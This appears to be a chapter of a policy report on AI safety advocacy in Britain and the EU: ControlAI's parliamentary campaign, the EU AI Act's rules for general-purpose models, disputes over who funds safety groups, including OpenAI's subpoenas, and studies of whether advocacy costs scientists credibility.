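| Late bargaining | The House of Lords amends, and the Commons accepts or reverses the changes | Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text in private |
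| After passage | Ministers write detailed regulations | The Commission and outside experts write codes, guidelines and technical standards |

The House of Lords is often the best place for campaigners to seek changes to a bill in Britain, because the government has no majority there and peers can debate any amendment they put forward. Ministers who expect to lose a vote may offer a milder amendment of their own. In the EU, campaigners should try to reach the rapporteur (the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a bill) and the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency, since they write the compromise texts.

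### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI, has run the largest safety campaign in the British Parliament. Its staff write to politicians they do not know, brief them on the risk of extinction, ask them to sign a public statement and then encourage them to act on it. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of which were attended in person by a parliamentarian. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, mostly met congressional staffers in Washington.

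In the statement, supporters note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Early on, MPs and their staff told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

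More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at more than 125 and named Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, as a leader of the campaign.

These numbers seem to contradict the trial in which British adults ranked extinction last among AI harms as a reason to act. But a briefing, unlike an advertisement, gives a skeptical listener time to ask questions. The statement is also easier to sign than it looks, because it attributes the extinction warning to other people and asks for something the Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

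The May figures come from lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. About half of the politicians who were not yet supporters signed after a meeting. Roughly three full-time staff did the work. The post compares the campaign with Zero Hour, a climate group that gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or 94 a year, about twice Zero Hour's rate.

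ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour is smaller when only Westminster supporters are counted, as they are in Zero Hour's total. ControlAI had 93 there, or 70 a year. García Martínez also dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the post does, which lowers the rate to about 59 a year. That is still fast for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar subject with no contacts in Parliament.

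The campaign had much less access to ministers than the AI industry did. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. The technology department alone held 314 of the industry meetings, around five a week. Meeting with industry is part of a minister's job, but a group that mainly knows backbenchers can only hope that those backbenchers will press the government.

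### What followed in Parliament

Supporters began with debate, the easiest tool they had. MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, in December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a Lords debate the next month, a peer asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Westminster Brief. On January 29, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened another debate, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

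In March 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill, already before Parliament, to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water. ControlAI advised on the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supports ControlAI's campaign, made a similar proposal in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

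ControlAI also wrote a complete bill and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. Sobel introduced the bill on September 8. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that it would ban systems able to seriously damage national security because they can neutralize or get around human authorities. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill in Congress, it would not ban a system merely for matching people at many tasks. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition.

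Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill. The government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a law but provides almost no time to pass it.

That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). It wanted to regulate the whole AI supply chain, a much broader aim than ControlAI's. A select committee can require ministers to reply to its recommendations but not to accept them.

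### The missing AI bill

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it then repeatedly delayed the bill. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed instead to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

At Labour's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer can buy licenses for its training data, and one that does not is more likely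 to be sued than prosecuted. Britain's lack of data centers also does not protect it from a model trained in the United States.

The government was more willing to change the cyber bill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on October 12 that ministers were considering how the bill could cover loss-of-control risks, for instance through reporting near misses. A week later, ministers proposed their own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation.

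Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, arguing that ministers could inspect and penalize developers anywhere in the world if, for example, a British energy company relied on their models. Smith also objected that Parliament would have about one day to examine the clause, which is a fair complaint about late amendments, including those that safety groups support.

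ControlAI's supporters had asked for this bill to include emergency powers over AI seven months before the government acted. But the government did not adopt the shutdown power they proposed, and OpenAI's summer incidents gave ministers a separate reason to act. The campaign probably contributed more by preparing wording and finding willing sponsors than by changing ministers' minds.

On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of systems that could soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

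- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He has come closer than any other British prime minister to ControlAI's account of the danger. His remedy, however, is closer to the disclosure and audit laws of California and Illinois. The four guardrails include no penalties and no ban on superintelligence. An agreement would still be valuable if the United States and China both joined, since Britain cannot regulate their laboratories alone.

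Prospects for a domestic bill remain poor. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a dedicated AI law, arguing that Britain could lose access to advanced models if it acted alone (IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026)). Smith cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure gives Reynolds some support, but Britain has no dedicated AI law, so such a law cannot be the only cause of delays.

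### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The EU passed a law regulating AI, the AI Act. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and set strict duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer could have escaped most duties, leaving them to the companies that built products on it.

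The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed out this gap in 2021 and lobbied MEPs and national governments to close it. The Council began to add provisions on general-purpose systems that autumn. Large American developers wanted most duties to fall on the businesses that used a model for risky purposes, and OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The release of ChatGPT then made the gap obvious to legislators. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed tiered duties, with the heaviest for the most capable models.

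The EU AI Act's binding rules for foundation models were nearly dropped in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Two European developers, Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, had argued that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral.

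The three countries had about 47 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council requires at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the population, so they needed only one more ally. Safety groups and researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, publicly urged the three governments to keep binding rules, and Parliament's negotiators refused to drop those rules.

The December 2023 compromise kept two tiers of rules. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, though the duties are lighter for many open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15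 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the maximum is $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

FLI had identified the gap before the subject drew wide attention, so its proposals were ready when ChatGPT created demand for them. Crediting FLI with the result would be too generous, since Parliament had its own reasons to resist the three governments.

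### The code of practice and the push for delay

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from almost 1,000 participants. Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Safety groups and companies could both argue during the drafting over what developers must test and report. Model developers also had separate workshops, which civil society groups criticized as privileged access.

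The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which applies whether or not the company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

That same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months because the technical standards companies needed were late. Civil society groups called this a rollback of people's rights. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

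The delay mattered less to groups concerned with catastrophic risk than to those concerned with discrimination, because it left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine the models' developers a year later.

### Rules for charities and lobbyists

A charity in England and Wales may campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but changing the law cannot be the purpose itself. A charity for public safety could therefore lobby for tests of AI models, while a group that exists to ban superintelligence would have to take another legal form. Charities have no fixed limit on campaign spending like the one American charities can choose. A British charity may not support a party or candidate. Any group that plans to spend more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning before a general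 election must register with the Electoral Commission.

Britain's lobbying register covers much less than the American one. It lists only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for a client, so ControlAI, which does its own lobbying, has no entry. The in-house lobbyists of Google and Meta are not listed either, although both companies also hire consultants who are.

The EU Transparency Register covers in-house lobbyists, and an organization generally needs an entry to meet commissioners or their senior staff. Companies declare an estimate of their annual spending on lobbying EU institutions. In entries current in late 2025, Meta declared about €10 million, and Apple and Microsoft about €7 million each. Nonprofits that do not represent commercial interests, such as FLI and The Future Society, declare their whole budget, which may include research and work outside Europe.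 Comparing these figures directly would therefore understate how much more the companies spend on EU lobbying. Meta's declared EU lobbying spending was about four times the total 2024 spending of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Which American tactics transfer

Of the tactics used in the United States, election spending is the least suited to the United Kingdom and the European Union. Britain bans political advertising on television and limits each outside group to spending less than £1 million nationwide in the year before a general election, about an eighth of what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores alone. Campaigning state by state also works poorly. The 32 supporters ControlAI won in the Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast legislatures have no vote on the cyber bill, and the AI Act largely stops EU countries from adding stricter rules on the subjects it covers.

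Writing a complete bill worked in California, where Senator Wiener could take a sponsor's bill to the governor even though the governor had not asked for it. The tactic failed in London, where Sobel could introduce ControlAI's bill but could not get the parliamentary time to pass it without the government's support.

Advocates have had more success amending bills that have to pass. American advocates of chip controls used the annual defense bill, and ControlAI's supporters used the cyber bill, which the government wanted for its own reasons. ControlAI's supporters did not get the shutdown power they sought, but the government accepted that the bill should deal with AI incidents. Ministers have promised to consult on the regulations that will specify which incidents companies must report.

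## Answering charges about who pays

Opponents of AI safety groups often say that a few billionaires are paying to frighten the public. The accusation combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A few donors fund most of the groups | Grant records and tax filings in which the same names supply most of the money |
| The groups hide this | Donors whom the groups refuse to name, or false statements about funding |
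| They coordinate a false impression of broad concern | Payments or instructions to people who pose as independent, and polls that find little concern among everyone else |
| The resulting rules favor particular companies | Provisions that burden a donor's rivals more than the donor, and signs that the donor pushed for them |

### From a fellowship program to the White House

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The grantmaker's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from AI's present harms and toward licensing rules that would favor established companies.

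In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that public distrust of AI was manufactured by what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had documented hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or moratoriums. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

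Weiss-Blatt linked these donors to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the Pentagon's Emil Michael called the ideology "dangerous". About 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, which makes them an easy target for Republicans. The left attacks them too. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

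That September, Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation of Anthropic and the groups around it. Two formal proceedings bear on who pays: OpenAI's use of subpoenas in a private lawsuit and a watchdog's complaint about the industry's own super PACs. Neither is a government inquiry into safety groups.

### How much money, and for what

A few donors do fund most of the field. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* attributes about 60 percent of external funding for AI safety to Open Philanthropy, and Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map attributes about 71 percent of $2.879 billion to Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, runs on a single $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

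The totals are much less reliable than the general pattern. The largest total comes from a Bull Moose Project report that Moynihan described in the *New York Post*.

| Amount | Who counted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $336 million | Longterm Wiki | Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety |
| Over $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Several donors' gifts to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
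| $2.879 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Her map of the wider network |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Past spending by a network centered on Coefficient Giving |
| $37.8 billion | Bull Moose Project | Further money that donors have pledged |

The October map attributes about $2 billion to Coefficient Giving, six times Longterm Wiki's figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. Newer grants may explain some of the gap, but a difference that large suggests the map uses a much wider definition of the field.

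Transfers between organizations can also inflate a total. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $8 million to a laboratory, adding both grants gives $18 million, though the foundation gave only $10 million. Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, is also a grantmaker, so adding its grants to those it received could count the same money twice.

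Pledges and forecasts don't belong in a total of past spending. The Bull Moose Project's $37.8 billion has not yet reached any group. Stan describes a possible $40 billion a year that depended on two AI companies' stock market listings.

Very little of the past funding paid for lobbying. In 2024 the CAIS Action Fund, Americans for Responsible Innovation and PauseAI US together spent about $5.2 million, roughly a tenth of the $50 million or so that Open Philanthropy alone spent on AI safety. Much of the three groups' money came from other sources. Adding Encode, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute's lobbying might double the $5.2 million, but that is a guess because their accounts don't clearly separate lobbying from other work.

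The sums grew quickly in 2026. Public First Action had raised more than $100 million by the end of July, counting Anthropic's second gift, but that is still only about 3.5 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total. Lobbying is arguably too narrow a measure, since fellowships and grants to journalists also influence policy. But Weiss-Blatt's total includes laboratory research on how to control AI models, so it does not measure spending on persuasion.

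### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

Many AI safety advocacy groups publish their funders, so the charge of concealment is wrong as a description of the whole field. Critics can map the groups' funding partly because of this disclosure. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026), an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, traced Encode's backers from a list on Encode's own website. The Forecasting Research Institute also states that Coefficient Giving provides most of its money.

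The charge of undisclosed funding is accurate for Public First Action. The group had given $24.3 million to its super PACs by November, and the public does not know who provided most of it. Transformer pointed out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 to one of its PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but Public First Action asks AI companies to disclose more than is standard, so this is a poor defense.

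Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC, so it is more open about them than its main opponent is about its own. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors. Greg Brockman's donations are public, but because he made them personally, OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms.

The network is less open about where its money goes. In Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission in May, the watchdog accused two of the network's super PACs of hiding the recipients of more than $10.5 million:

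- Think Big, the Democratic arm, had paid 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants LLC.
- American Mission, the Republican arm, had paid about 94 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. The watchdog found only one other client for Summit Ridge, a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

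The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies are shells and that the super PACs must therefore name the firms that did the work. *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow the law. The pattern of payments is suspicious, but the complaint is only an accusation. If it is correct, the missing names matter because a vendor shared by a candidate and a super PAC can be evidence of illegal coordination.

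Hidden vendors are still a different problem from hidden donors. A voter in Texas could find out that Marc Andreessen had helped pay for an advertisement, but not who made it. A voter who saw an advertisement from Public First's side could often learn only that a nonprofit had paid for it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI tried to find out through the courts who was funding its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion to a for-profit business, and in August 2025 OpenAI began demanding documents from nonprofits that had also criticized the conversion. At least seven received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston.

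OpenAI asked for more than evidence of a link to Musk. It told the Midas Project to name every funder, with dates and amounts, and to hand over its communications about OpenAI's governance. It asked Encode for all documents about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI", while California's legislature was still debating the bill. It reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

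Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. The Decoder quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying that the main goal was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in competitors.

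Encode answered that Musk did not fund it, and it refused to produce any documents. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that OpenAI had "not said anything since". He called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics, and said he had kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 so the fight would not overshadow the bill. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

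O'Leary's question was reasonable. By October 2026 Encode's published supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. So one of Encode's backers had a stake in a rival of OpenAI, though not in Musk's company. But OpenAI could have asked Encode about its funding without asking whom it had talked to about a bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field he found it hard to see how even the funding question was relevant to Musk's lawsuit.

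The court also had doubts, and in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery, for the time being, about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI still served the Future of Life Institute with a subpoena in October. Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, when a jury decided that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, it did not settle who was funding OpenAI's critics.

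The subpoenas still caused trouble for the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, but every insurer Johnston approached refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. The episode also drew public criticism from OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam.

### Who organized the alarm, and who organized the backlash?

Wang's main evidence of coordination concerns the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize it, and Wang traces their leaders and funders to effective altruism through old jobs, forum accounts and donations. The organizers had openly acknowledged that help. Some of the links are also weak, including one through the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to champion technological progress. Wang shows that many of these people know one another and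 share donors, but not that the 1,300 employees who signed were insincere. The Hugging Face attack that preceded the letter was also real, regardless of who used it afterward.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a harder case for the safety groups. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon held his views long before he joined the industry and had a network ready to promote him, but grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking his interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any third party. If the sources are right, he misled the public about his publicity, which would damage his credibility but would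 not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, investigated the advocates' critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another targeted the model evaluator METR. All nine surged right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or other political groups opposed to regulation.

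Johnston's method has the same weakness as Wang's. He picked accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so he can't tell how much of the total criticism came from people with industry ties. He concedes that some prolific critics had no such ties. People reacting to a post with 173 million views could also produce a sudden surge without secretly planning it.

Payments and shared scripts are better evidence of manufactured opinion than timing is. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites a *Wired* report that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Influencers attacking a chip bill also made the same typo, which suggests a shared script, although nobody has shown who paid for those posts. By this standard, the evidence is stronger against the industry's side.

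### Do the usual replies work?

Advocates often reply that an argument is no less true because a billionaire paid for it. That is correct when readers can check the argument themselves, as when they read SB 53 to see whether it requires audits. The reply is weaker for a safety test that outsiders can't repeat, because they have to trust the tester. Funding also affects which questions researchers ask, and checking published work won't reveal the studies that nobody funded.

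The other common reply is that the public worries about AI without prompting from donors. A *Politico* poll reported by Forlini found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. But the poll came after years of funded warnings and two weeks of coverage of Coxon, so it can't show that the concern arose independently. Publicity clearly has an effect, since Johnston himself cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week after the resignation than in the previous year.

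People's specific worries are better evidence that donors didn't invent the public's unease about AI. If they had, one would expect people to repeat the donors' main message, which is extinction, but extinction came last in the message tests, behind jobs and harm to children. Voters also rejected data centers over electricity bills and noise, which are not concerns of Coefficient Giving's AI safety program. Donors have probably made the fear of extinction more prominent, though.

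### Do the rules favor the donors?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. There is a real conflict of interest. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million. By Bass's count, Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million early in 2025. Chen (2026), a grantmaker, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is tied to AI.

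Bass overstates an indirect link in concluding that METR, which Anthropic favors as an outside evaluator, is "on Anthropic's payroll" because METR's funders profit when Anthropic grows. As shareholders, those funders would also lose money if a regulator blocked Anthropic's models, so their investments give them reasons to oppose many of the laws that safety groups want. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) adds that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests.

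An evaluator may go easy on a company its funders own. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its ratings method. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. Three downgrades suggest that its ratings are not simply lenient, but readers should not have to infer its independence from the results.

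The laws give the capture theory only limited support. SB 53's main duties fall on Anthropic as well as its largest rivals and spare small developers. Anthropic did gain a modest advantage, because it already did most of what the law requires while some competitors did not. However, the company lobbied to weaken SB 1047, and in October 2026 safety advocates attacked its leaked draft law, which they would have been less likely to do if Anthropic controlled the movement through its donations.

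Licensing would favor large companies more than requiring public incident reports would, because large companies can better withstand the delay of waiting for a license. An advocacy group that takes money from a large company should therefore expect harder questions if it lobbies for licensing than if it lobbies for incident reports.

### What the groups could disclose

Safety groups could answer most of the charge of secrecy without waiting for a change in the law. They could publish:

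- every donor who gives more than, say, $10,000 a year, with the amount
- the share of the budget that comes from the largest donor
- any large stakes that major donors hold in AI companies
- the original donors of money that a 501(c)(4) passes to a super PAC
- the firms and influencers they pay, and any help they give to open letters or whistleblowers

The industry's groups could do the same, and Leading the Future could start by naming the companies that made its advertisements.

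Donors have some reason to want privacy. A donor who works for an AI company may fear for their job, and OpenAI's subpoenas show that a powerful company may try to obtain donors' names. Disclosing only donations above a threshold would protect small donors. A group can also publish its funders while refusing to hand over its conversations with legislators and confidential sources, which is roughly the position Encode eventually took.

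Disclosure would not make the field less dependent on a few donors, and that dependence may grow. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A group that wants to stay free to oppose Anthropic could cap how much of its budget comes from the company's shareholders, but with so few other large donors, it might have to stay small.

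## Advocating without losing research credibility

AI safety groups often ask researchers to explain dangers that legislators cannot see for themselves. There is a simple argument that researchers should do no more than that. Lawmakers rely on researchers because they seem impartial. Researchers who advocate look partial, so they lose the trust that made their advocacy effective.

The first premise is only partly true. Legislators get useful information from openly partial lobbyists because they know whom each lobbyist works for and can often check the claims. They cannot check a test of an unreleased AI model, so they have to trust the tester. That trust may depend more on the tester's motives than on neutrality. *There is not one public*, a paper on how Americans judge scientists, cites research suggesting that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy if they think the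 scientists are acting in the public interest. If so, a hidden financial stake could damage a tester's credibility more than an openly stated opinion would.

### What the experiments found

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy makes a climate scientist less credible. They recruited 1,235 people, according to IFLScience, and showed them a short biography of a fictional Dr. Dave Wilson and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. The post had six versions. The mildest reported a recent rise in carbon dioxide, while others called for general action or for a specific measure, such as limiting emissions from coal plants or building more nuclear plants.

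One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that only the nuclear post hurt Wilson's credibility, and Eos reported that the drop was slight. The team suspected that readers objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy. The 2017 study tested a very mild form of advocacy, since participants never saw the interview and none of the posts was partisan. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned scientists not to treat the result as a "green light".

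Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of a much more political act. Half of the 4,260 American participants read about the journal *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half read about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust by 0.85 standard deviations on whether *Nature* was well informed and by 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. On a bell curve, a drop of 0.85 standard deviations moves someone from the middle to about the bottom fifth.

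The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose articles from *Nature*. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37 percent of the Trump supporters who had not seen the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*. The figure was 14 percentage points lower among those who had seen it. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though by much less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Zhang measured these reactions only once, so they may have faded. A less famous organization might also do less harm to the reputation of science as a whole.

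Protest seems to fall between these two cases. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent than the lecturer (5.44 vs. 5.65 out of 7) but agreed with both about equally.

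In a second experiment, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for a scientist who taught and organized lectures, and they also trusted the activist's field less. The effect was smaller among left-leaning participants and those who already trusted science. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of activism, because the scientist who taught was also praised in the description for giving "evidence-based information".

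Calls for regulation may be riskier than Kotcher's results suggest. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues ran a similar experiment on several topics, including flu and marijuana. Thürmer and colleagues report that climate scientists in that study gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns but not when they recommended regulation.

### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments involved AI researchers, whom the public already trusts less than other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which Americans rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their greatest concern was that AI research would have unintended consequences. The rating may be low partly because so many AI researchers work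 for companies. *Public perception of scientists* cites a 2016 survey in which 40 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, but only 18 percent had that much confidence in major companies.

Opinions of AI researchers differ much less by party than opinions of climate scientists. Walter and colleagues found a gap of 0.28 points between liberals' and conservatives' overall ratings of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. AI researchers can therefore still be heard by both parties, and endorsing candidates would put that at risk. The gap for AI scientists may have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism.

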